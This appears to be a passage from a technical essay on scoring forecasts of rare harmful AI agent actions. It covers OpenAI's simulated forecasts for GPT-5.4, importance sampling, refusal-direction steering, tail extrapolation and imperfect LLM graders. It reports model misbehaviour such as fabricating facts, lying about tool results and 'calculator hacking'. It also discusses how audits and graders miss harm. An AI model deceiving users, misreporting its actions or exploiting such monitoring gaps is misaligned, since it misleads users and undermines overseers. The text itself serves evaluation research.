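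De Punder and colleagues compared ways of focusing a score on a region, using forecasts of share prices, inflation and Dutch temperatures. For each score, they found the set of forecasting methods that a test could not rule out as the best. These sets were on average 1.8 times as large with conditional scores as with censored scores. The ratio fell to 1.2 when they added a log score for whether the outcome fell in the region. This is a reason to prefer censoring to conditioning, but not evidence that either is better than an unweighted score.

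### What weights add in the running example

Censoring does not change the comparison between the honest predictor and the complacent one, because both give the same relative probabilities for finishing and asking. With or without censoring, the honest predictor leads by an average of 0.036 nats, and the difference between their penalties has a standard deviation of 0.46.

Censoring helps when the predictors disagree about harmless actions. Suppose one predictor assigns the correct probabilities to both harmful actions but gives asking 5% instead of 9%. Another understates harm as the complacent predictor does and gives asking 14.7%. Their errors about asking lower their average scores equally, so the first predictor's lead is still 0.036 nats. Under the ordinary log score, those errors raise the standard deviation to 0.57, and censoring brings it back to 0.46. The lead then reaches twice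 its standard error after about 640 runs instead of 1,000. Censoring can't remove the remaining variation because it comes mostly from the harmful runs.

The benefit is greater when the better forecaster of harm is much worse at forecasting everything else, like the earlier predictor that could not predict whether the agent would finish or ask. The ordinary log score ranks that predictor below the complacent one, and more data would only make that ranking more certain, whereas censoring reverses the order.

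An evaluator who wants harm itself to count for more needs the graded score from the weighting view, which gives harmful actions a weight of 100 and harmless ones a weight of 1. This table shows the honest predictor's average lead under three scores, and that lead divided by the standard deviation of the difference between runs.

| Score | Lead over complacent | Lead ÷ variation | Lead over alarmist | Lead ÷ variation |
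|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| Graded, weights 100 and 1 | 3.25 | 0.083 | 3.21 | 0.45 |
| Brier, harm only | 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.24 | 2.48 |

The weight multiplies the lead over the complacent predictor by 90, but it also multiplies the variation by 85, so an evaluator would need only about 10% fewer runs to detect the difference. Detecting the alarmist takes about ten times as many runs with the weight as under the log score, though the alarmist is easy to detect either way.

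The gain is small because the honest and complacent predictors disagree only about how likely harm is. Only the number of harmful runs can tell them apart, and the choice of score changes only how many it takes to put the honest predictor ahead. In a test of 1,000 runs, where about ten should end in harm, the honest predictor leads under the graded score if at least two do. It needs at least three under the log score and six under the Brier score.

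However, extra weight can separate two imperfect predictors that get about the same log score, such as the earlier ones that forecast 6.3% and 0.01% for a true risk of 1%. The higher forecast's lead under the graded score would reach twice its standard error after about 1,300 runs, 13 of them harmful.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

In the largest published test of this kind for AI misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues scored forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model then labelled the replies, using separate instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that received its label. After the release, they used the same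 model and instructions to label real replies, drawn from about 700,000 conversations held between 12 and 26 March.

Eleven of the categories covered disallowed content, such as extremism and hate. The other nine mostly covered dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

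The main comparison was with a very simple forecast, that each rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues registered the score in advance. If K of N replies show a misbehaviour and the forecast rate is q, the penalty is

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N.

This is the log score for a yes-or-no event, averaged over all replies. To avoid infinite penalties, they added half a case to every count before turning it into a forecast. They then took the plain average over the 20 categories.

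The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. About 66% of the possible combinations of signs gave an average difference at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (p = 0.66), so this test does not support the claim that the simulation beats last period's rates.

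The published result is the third version. Williams and colleagues first registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. On average, the new forecasts did better than the old rates (p = 0.20). After seeing the outcomes, the team found that one of the old rates had been copied wrongly, as 74 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting it made the old rates much more accurate in that category. By my calculation, this correction accounts for nearly all of the change in the average difference between the two sets of forecasts, including its change of sign.

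Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with forecasts based on OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories that could be compared, and also on average (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

### Choosing categories after the fact

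OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) stresses a more favourable result for categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the old rates in eight of the 11 such categories.

But this selects cases by their outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Because of how the categories were selected, a forecast of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one of them. It is never wrong by that much in the nine categories left out, and the simulation won only three of those.

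It is safer to select categories by the forecast. In the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and it was more accurate than the old rate in four of them. Its predictions of large changes were therefore no more reliable than assuming no change.

The evidence on the direction of change is stronger, because the usual test prompts, which the simulation is compared with here, also predict rises and falls. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, while the test prompts correctly predicted seven.

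### Common misbehaviour decides the average

The plain average gives each category the same formal weight, but common kinds of misbehaviour dominate it. The table shows the actual rate, both forecasts and the difference in penalty for five categories. A positive difference means the simulation did worse.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate per 100,000 | Simulation | Old rate | Difference (10⁻⁵ nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
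| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | −6.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Sum over all 20 | | | | +64.6 |

The differences for fabricated facts and lying about tools nearly cancel out. In absolute terms, these two and calculator hacking make up 81% of the total difference, while the eleven kinds of disallowed content together make up 7%. Extremism had risen 5.6-fold since GPT-5.2, the largest proportional rise among the kinds of disallowed content. The simulation came closer to the new extremism rate than the old rate did, but this hardly affected the average.

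This follows from the log score. For a small actual rate θ and forecast q, the penalty in excess of a perfect forecast's is about

θ [log(θ/q) − 1 + q/θ].

The term in brackets depends only on the ratio between θ and q. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism, so the penalty for being wrong by a given factor is about 70 times as large for fabricated facts.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, raise a similar concern about rankings of whole models. They used a model to judge replies to ordinary public chats, and ranked 11 models by how often the judge found something wrong. The ranking almost matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misconduct such as deception and resisting oversight (rank correlation 0.97). One explanation they offer is that common, milder faults also drive Petri's overall scores,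 so its ranking may be less informative about serious misconduct than its design suggests.

### Errors measured as ratios

Williams and colleagues care more about the ratio between the forecast and actual rates than about the absolute error, so for most of their analysis they use a multiplicative error, which divides the larger rate by the smaller. A forecast of 10 when the actual rate is 20 has an error of 2, and so does a forecast of 40. An error of a given size counts the same for extremism as for fabricated facts.

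OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across its forecasts, but in the worst case, calculator hacking, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become rarer, but its rate tripled. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real environment.

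The multiplicative error is easy to understand, but it isn't a proper score for rates. Its logarithm is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two rates, and Lerch and colleagues note that absolute error rewards forecasting the median. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that a fault is fixed, and expects it to show in 1 reply per 100,000 if it is fixed and 50 per 100,000 if it isn't. Under the log score, the developer does best by reporting the expected rate, 20.6 per 100,000. Under the multiplicative error, the developer does best by understating it, reporting 1 per 100,000 if the evaluator averages the logarithms of the errors, or 5.8 if the evaluator averages the errors themselves.

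### Weights fixed beforehand

An evaluator can make rare categories count without giving up propriety, by multiplying each category's log penalty by a weight set before the outcomes are known. One natural choice is to divide by the old rate, so that a given proportional error counts about equally in every category whose rate hasn't changed much. (Dividing by the rate observed afterwards would make the score improper again. In the example of the uncertain fault, the best report would be about 1.6.)

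With these weights, extremism counts as much as lying about tools in the published figures, with differences of −1.51 and −1.50. The difference for fabricated facts shrinks to +0.37. The simulation still does worse on average, now because of calculator hacking, which contributes +5.18 to a total of +1.96. The same test of signs would give a p-value of about 0.55. On the eleven kinds of disallowed content alone, the simulation would have done better, but almost entirely because of extremism. The weight for extremism is also uncertain, since the old rate of 0.8 per 100,000 is based on only a few cases.

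The weights could instead reflect how serious each kind of misbehaviour is. If every other category keeps a weight of one, the simulation wins once extremism has a weight of about 49 or more. People would disagree about whether an answer that helps extremists is at least 49 times as bad as an invented fact. Because the winner depends on that judgement, evaluators should register the weights along with the forecasts, so that they can't later choose weights that make their preferred method win.

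## Can forecasts of very rare actions be checked at all?

OpenAI could check its forecast for extremism because about five in every 100,000 replies showed it. An action that occurs once in ten million runs would probably not appear in a test of ordinary size, and for some claims about extremes, no proper score would work even with unlimited runs. But unlike a meteorologist, an evaluator can often rerun the same situation, because an agent is software.

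### What scores miss in the tail

Suppose a predictor forecasts how many dollars of damage a run will do, and the damage has no upper limit. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that such a forecast can have entirely the wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. This holds for every proper score, as long as the expected scores are finite.

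The proof mixes a sliver of a second distribution into the true one. Let G be the true distribution, F one with a heavier tail, and λ the share of F in the mixture. With L(p, q) again standing for the expected penalty when p is true and q is the forecast, the mixture's excess penalty is at most

λ/(1 − λ) × [L(F, G) − L(F, F)].

The bracket is fixed, so a small enough λ makes the excess as small as you like. But far enough into the tail, F's share of the mixture outweighs G's for any positive λ, so the mixture has F's tail.

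For example, suppose the damage follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1,000. A forecast mixes this distribution with a second one, which has a weight of one in a million and exceeds x dollars with probability 1,000/x. The true probability of damage above $1 million is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, but the forecast puts it at one in a billion and implies infinite average damage. Yet the forecast's expected log score is at most a millionth of a nat worse than the best possible. A similar bound applies when the true distribution includes a small heavy-tailed component and the forecast omits it, again provided the expected scores are finite.

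The theorem applies to properties such as the largest possible damage and the *tail index*, which describes how fast probability falls as damage increases. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) reports that taking the maximum of several scores doesn't avoid the problem, and proposes a ranking method that uses the largest observations after normalising them. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often care about something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which scores can evaluate better.

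The theorem doesn't prevent us from scoring the probability of a listed action. Mixing a millionth of the alarmist's forecast into the honest one raises the forecast risk of harm from 1% to 1.00005%, and the mixture should get a nearly perfect score because it is nearly right. Only one claim about a listed action runs into the same difficulty, the claim that the agent will never take it. If the agent never deletes files, a forecast of one in a trillion scores practically the same as a forecast of zero.

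### What a clean test still allows

If an action has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So 1,000 runs without harm are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Ruling out rates above the complacent predictor's 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs without harm, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million.

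Below that limit, the test can't distinguish between small rates. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the count is almost always zero whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Measuring a rate takes many more runs than bounding it. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a 10% error takes about ten million runs, enough to observe about 100 events.

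The limit of 3/n also applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If only 20 of the 1,000 clean runs contained planted instructions, the risk of harm in runs of that kind could still be as high as 14%.

### Checking the tail separately

Evaluators can check calibration in the tail as well as the score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops such a check for numerical forecasts. The evaluator chooses a high threshold and compares the number of outcomes above it with the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The evaluator then checks whether the sizes of those outcomes follow the distribution forecast for that region.

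For an agent, the harmful set can replace the region above the threshold. In 10,000 runs of the running example, the first comparison immediately shows that the complacent predictor implies far too few harmful runs and the alarmist predictor far too many. Both predictors pass the second comparison, so used alone it would miss the same errors as conditional likelihood.

This check is still needed when forecasts are well calibrated over all outcomes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that forecasts that look calibrated overall can be miscalibrated for extreme events. It also notes that training on a proper score may not produce calibrated forecasts if the model can't match the true distribution, and discusses adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the training objective.

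The check still needs enough harmful runs to be informative. If a correct forecast implies ten harmful runs, the count will still vary by chance, falling between five and fifteen in about nine tests out of ten. The check also passes a predictor that gives every run in the mixed batch a 1% risk, as any calibration test would.

### Running the agent again

An evaluator who saves the agent's conversation, its files and the state of its tools can restart it from that point many times. *Divergent Paths* did this with final diagnoses, drawing each one ten times. If the agent does harm in a share f of k reruns and the forecast was q, then

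(q − f)² − f(1 − f)/(k − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of (q − p)², the part of the Brier penalty that comes from the forecast's error. A single outcome can't separate this error from the p(1 − p) that even a perfect forecast incurs.

Sampling a model many times can reveal rare harmful answers that a single sample would probably miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. With few samples per request, it answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 samples per request it answered more.

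An evaluator can't always restart an agent from a saved state, because live websites change and people remember what the agent told them. The evaluator may have to simulate the websites and people instead, but differences between simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts. Even when restarting is possible, measuring a 1% risk to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 reruns from one saved state, and measuring a 0.01% risk with the same relative precision takes about a million.

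### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by using a second agent that does harm more often and correcting for the difference.

1. Build an altered version of the agent that is more likely to take harmful actions.
2. Run the altered version from the saved state many times, in a sandbox.
3. For each harmful run, divide the probability that the real agent would produce exactly that text by the probability that the altered version would. This ratio is the run's weight.
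4. Add up the weights of the harmful runs and divide by the total number of runs, harmless ones included.

In the running example, suppose the altered agent deletes files 40% of the time and sends data out 10% of the time. The weights are 0.008/0.4 for a deletion and 0.002/0.1 for sending data out, both 0.02. About 50 of 100 runs end in harm, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.02/100, or 1%. Its standard error is 0.1 percentage points, and it would take 9,900 runs of the real agent to get a standard error that small.

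An agent can word one deletion in dozens of ways, which made the log score difficult to use earlier, but this method removes that difficulty. We can calculate the weight from the probability of only the wording that the altered agent produced, because the average accounts for the other wordings.

Because the estimate is unbiased, the evaluator can use it in a proper score in place of the outcome. When the only outcomes are harm and no harm, the log penalty becomes −r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q), where r is the estimated risk and q is the forecast probability of harm. With 100 runs of the altered agent, the honest predictor's lead over the complacent one is nearly eight times its standard error, compared with 0.8 times for 100 ordinary runs. This comparison needs more harmful runs, which importance sampling provides and the previous section's weights on harmful actions do not.

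The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered agent rarely takes one of the harmful actions. Suppose this agent deletes files in half its runs but sends data out in only one of 10,000. Sending data out then has a weight of 20. In 99% of tests with 100 runs, the agent never sends data out, and the estimate is about 0.8%. In most of the other tests it does so once, and the estimate is about 21%. The average over many tests is still correct, but someone who runs only one test will usually underestimate the risk and have no warning of it.

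### Tests on language models

Angell and colleagues built their altered models by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly removed it. They could keep the output close to the original model's by blending the two models' probabilities for each word or by switching to the original after the first few words. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

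Their importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and they report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, however, the 10,000 ordinary samples used as the reference would contain about one harmful answer on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in the reference sample. If a request's true rate is one in 100,000, only about a tenth of reference sets of 10,000 would contain a harmful answer, and those sets would overestimate the rate at least tenfold. The agreement is therefore convincing evidence for more common harms but weak evidence for the rarest ones.

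Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training. The estimated risk often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, a paraphrase raised it from 0.02% to 45%. So a predictor can be right about one saved state and far off about a similar-looking one.

Their experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason at length first. Long agent runs are harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. If each ratio independently differs from 1 by typically 10%, the weight of a 1,000-word run typically varies by a factor of about 24 in either direction.

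Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control this by training the altered model's weights. The training makes the event more common but penalizes departures from the original model, and the penalty rises when the importance weights become unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. The easiest events to verify were whether particular tokens appear. For those rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used for training.

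With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude. An event estimated at one in 100 million might then have a true probability of one in six million. Such estimates are useful for deciding whether a risk is negligible but too coarse to separate two good predictors. The appearance of a token is also much easier to define and to train toward than a data leak spread over several tool calls.

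Physicists use other methods for rare events, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt one in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. The method cuts a text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result so that the sample increasingly favors unusual texts in a known way. They used it to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling did, with narrower confidence intervals.

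Some of their tail estimates changed substantially when they doubled the number of steps, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually toward the event, as readability does, and a yes-or-no outcome such as "deleted the database" doesn't provide one. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

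Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend Qwen 3 4B with a version of it that no longer tends to refuse. They measure how often the model complies with a harmful request at blends where compliance is common, then extrapolate to the original model. In their data, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the blend approached the original model, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

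One study took requests that a model had refused in 100 trials and tried to identify those it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Its method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer trials. The study measured success by AUC, which shows that the method ranks requests well but not that its estimated rates are accurate enough to serve as a reference for a predictor. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no altered model and instead takes more samples from partly written outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare behavior.

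### Which errors in a rate should cost most

An evaluator who has a trusted rate can judge other forecasts of that rate against it. Wu and Hilton did this with small transformers, testing methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a model output a particular token. They chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, established the true rates from about four billion inputs, and limited each method to about 65,000 model calls.

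Their score was the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true rate is p and the estimate is q, it equals

p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

It is proper, and for small rates it penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, whereas the log score does the opposite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, place both scores in one family by giving each threshold t from the section on decisions the weight t^(−α). A larger α puts more weight on low thresholds. The table shows the penalties for tenfold errors, leaving out a factor that depends only on the true rate.

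| α | Score for small rates | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 0.41 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | Midpoint | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 6.70 | 1.40 |

An overseer who fears underestimates more than false alarms would choose an α above 1.5. Parulekar and Liu also add a small constant to t, which keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. In their experiments, the best estimator depended on α. Theirs often did best when both errors were penalized equally, but a rival that tended to overestimate could do best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

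To make rare and common events count equally, they also multiply each penalty by a power of the true rate. They argue that this can't encourage misreporting, because the weight doesn't depend on the estimate. This holds only if the forecaster knows the true rate. With α at 1.5, the developer in the previous section who was unsure whether a fault was fixed would do best to report 5.2 per 100,000, although the expected rate is 20.6. The Itakura–Saito loss (α = 2) avoids the problem because it counts all events equally without the extra weight.

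### From tested prompts to deployment

Even accurate rates for 1,000 prompts don't include the rate for the worst prompt among the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to that rate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability p that each tested prompt produces a given bad output, convert it to −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest values. Under extreme value theory, for many distributions, these values should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They extend the line to forecast the rate for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

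In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. The average error over all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the converted values.

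Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions, such as seeking power, but they used multiple-choice questions rather than agents that could act.

The forecast depends on the shape of a tail, so Brehmer and Strokorb's warning applies to it. Good results at 90,000 prompts can't show that the line stays straight up to a billion. Jones and colleagues tested at most a thousandfold extrapolation. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask, and attackers do so deliberately.

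### Test sets with extra risky situations

An evaluator can also get more harmful runs by testing more of the situations that lead to them. In the mixed batch, 2% of real runs contain planted instructions, and half of those end in harm. Suppose the evaluator builds a test of 1,000 runs, 500 with planted instructions and 500 without. The remedy for the distorted mix is to weight each run by

real frequency of its situation / frequency in the test.

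Runs with planted instructions get a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and the others get 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. These weights come from the same importance-sampling formula, applied to situations instead of actions. The table shows the expected Brier penalties for harm.

| Predictor | Real mix | Enriched test, no weights | Enriched test, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning (50% or zero) | 0.0050 | 0.125 | 0.0050 |
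| Always 1% | 0.0099 | 0.245 | 0.0099 |
| Always 25% | 0.0675 | 0.188 | 0.0675 |

Without weights, a predictor that always forecasts 25% scores better than one that always forecasts 1%, because 25% is the rate of harm in the enriched test. The weights recover the scores for the real mix of runs. The enriched test also gives a more precise estimate of the risk in dangerous runs, to within about 2 percentage points from 500 such runs, compared with about 11 from the 20 in an ordinary test of the same size.

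To set the weights, an evaluator must know how common each situation is in real use. *SCARCE* assumes that most users are harmless and a small share are hostile, and an evaluator could vary that share to see whether the ranking changes. OpenAI avoided having to estimate these frequencies by starting from real conversations. A collection of successful attacks usually has no known sampling frequency. Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can find behaviour too rare ever to matter and miss behaviour that users will encounter.

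Every situation that occurs in real use must also have some chance of entering the test. Large weights remain a problem. If an agent unexpectedly does harm in a run without planted instructions, that run counts 49 times as much as a run with them, so the evaluator should not cut the number of ordinary runs too far.

This works because the evaluator chooses the situations before the agent acts. Selecting transcripts because they ended badly brings back the forecaster's dilemma. If the evaluator also keeps a known share of the harmless transcripts, the scores can still be corrected by weighting each group by its share of the logs divided by its share of the sample. With 1% harm in the logs and 50% in the sample, harmful transcripts would get a weight of 0.02 and harmless ones 1.98. Weighting can't remove the dilemma from an archive of incident reports, because the archive contains no harmless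 transcripts.

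## Unlisted actions, wrong labels and predictions that change the outcome

All the calculations so far assume that the evaluator listed every possible action in advance, that someone labelled each run correctly, and that the forecast did not affect what happened next. All three assumptions can fail once an oversight tool is in daily use, and some scores remain much more reliable than others when they do.

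### Actions nobody listed

Suppose the agent in the running example does something outside the four modes, such as giving itself administrator rights. The four predictors divided all their probability among the listed actions, so each gave this one zero and gets an infinite log penalty. The Brier penalty is finite, but it is lower for the wrong predictor. It equals 1 plus the sum of the squared forecasts, which is 1.82 for the honest predictor and 1.25 for the flat one. Censored likelihood can fail unnoticed, because it treats everything outside the harmful set as harmless, and the set can't include an action nobody thought of. Distance-based scores handle unlisted actions best, because a predictor that writes out continuations can produce such actions, and the evaluator can measure how far the agent's action was from them.

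The usual way to handle unlisted actions is to add an "other" category. A predictor can set that category's probability using an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next run shows a new type of action is roughly the share of past runs whose type has occurred exactly once. If 3 of 3,000 logged runs contain an action type seen only once, "other" should get about 0.1%. This assumes that the next run resembles the logged ones, which may not be true of a newly released model.

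An "other" category gives a predictor credit for expecting an unlisted action, even if it expected a different one from the one that occurred. It also mixes harmless novelties with dangerous ones, so an overseer can't do much with the probability assigned to it. Two categories, "other, harmful" and "other, harmless", would be better, defined by consequences such as whether the action exposes data. Whoever classifies each new action after it happens should not see the forecasts, because the classification can decide which predictor scores best.

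How the listed actions are grouped can also decide which predictor scores better. The table shows the excess penalties for two predictors. One, from the section on decisions, swaps the probabilities of the two harmful actions. The other halves both probabilities and adds the amount removed to the probability of asking.

| Predictor | Log, modes separate | Log, harm merged | Brier, modes separate | Brier, harm merged |
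|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the harms | 0.0083 | 0 | 0.000072 | 0 |
| Halves the harms | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.000042 | 0.000050 |

Merging the harmful modes reverses the ranking under both scores. Merging modes can raise an excess Brier penalty, as it does here for the predictor that halves the harms, but it cannot raise an excess log penalty. If the harms need different remedies, the evaluator has to keep the modes separate from the start, because a forecast for a merged category doesn't give probabilities for its parts.

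### How rare a new behaviour can be and still escape an audit

Williams and colleagues estimated how common a misbehaviour could be without their audit finding it. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real replies, they registered the hypothesis that every new kind of misbehaviour would occur in fewer than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. Their audit used a sample of about 700,000 and found none.

At a rate of 2.9 in 100,000, a sample of that size should contain about 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Williams and colleagues assumed that the sampled cases are independent, that there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and that the audit never overlooks a kind that appears at least ten times. The chance of missing any kind that occurs at a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 or higher is then at most ten times 0.5%, or 5%.

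The limit on the number of new kinds hardly matters, since allowing a hundred would raise the threshold only to 3.4 in 100,000. The assumption of perfect detection matters much more. If the audit needs to recognise ten cases but recognises only half of those that occur, the threshold doubles to 5.7 in 100,000, and if it recognises a fifth, the threshold rises to 14. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because the behaviour was fairly common.

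Cases might not be independent if one prompt spreads among users and causes a burst of similar ones. The sample also left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the threshold doesn't apply to them. Even where it does apply, a type of misbehaviour just below the threshold could occur more than 2,800 times a day in a product that gives 100 million replies a day.

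### Labels from an imperfect grader

In large tests, a language model usually decides which runs count as harmful. A proper score then rewards predicting that grader. Let s be the share of harmful runs that the grader flags, f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, and p the true rate of harm. The share of runs it flags is

m = sp + f(1 − p).

Suppose harm occurs in 1 run in 10,000, and the grader catches every case but also flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. It then flags about 11 runs in 10,000, 10 of them harmless. A predictor scored on the grader's labels gets its best expected score by forecasting the rate of flagged runs.

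The same wrong forecast is optimal under every strictly proper score, but the log score penalizes the true forecast most heavily. With these labels, a true forecast of 1 in 10,000 receives an excess log penalty of 0.0016 nats, more than its entire expected penalty of 0.0010 nats with correct labels. Its excess Brier penalty is only one millionth. The same grader has little effect when harm is more common. In the running example, it moves the best forecast of harm from 1% to 1.1%.

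A predictor can also raise its score by learning which harmless runs the grader mislabels, such as those of a system administrator who deletes files all day. In a reweighted enriched test, a false flag on an ordinary run counts far more than one on a risky run.

Graders also miss harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judges agents handling customers' transactions. In one part of the data, the judge reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. A predictor scored against labels like these would get its best score by giving defects a probability of zero.

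Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so some grading errors should affect the forecast and the outcome alike. But the comparison still uses the rates measured by the graders, which may differ from the true rates. They found extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, so a false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000 would account for more than 40% of the extremism labels. They also note that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

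### Correcting for the grader's errors

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations typically report the judge's raw rate, without a confidence interval. If people check a sample of runs by hand, they can estimate s and f and solve the equation above for the true rate:

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With the figures above, it corrects 11 in 10,000 back to 1 in 10,000.

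Measuring f precisely enough is difficult. If people check 1,000 harmless runs by hand, there is a 37% chance that the grader flagged none of them, which leaves the corrected rate at 11 in 10,000. There is another 37% chance that it flagged exactly one, which gives the right rate. If it flagged two or more, the corrected rate is negative. To estimate f with a standard error of half the true rate of harm, people would have to check about 400,000 harmless runs.

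*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the same problem for rare violations and plans its hand-checking around the number of harmless items. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 hand-checked cases per group were too few for a precise corrected rate. It adds that a larger sample would still have to represent the cases the evaluator applies the correction to.

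Reading only the flagged runs takes much less work. In a million runs, the grader in the example flags about 1,100, and people who read them all can remove every false flag. Misses are harder to fix. If the grader catches only half of the 100 harmful runs, the other 50 are among about 999,000 unflagged ones, and a random check of 10,000 of those has only about a 40% chance of finding any. If the judge flags nothing, the formula doesn't help, because the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* concludes that, without human data, a judge's rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

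Correcting the overall rate doesn't correct the score of each forecast. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do that when the error rates are known. For a yes-or-no event, their method amounts to replacing the label z, which is 1 for a flagged run and 0 otherwise, with

r = (z − f) / (s − f),

and using r in the score as if it were the outcome. In the example, a flagged run counts as 1 and an unflagged one as about −0.001. These values average out to the true rate, so the honest forecast again has the best expected score. The false flags still add noise, so the evaluator needs about 11 times as many runs as with perfect labels.

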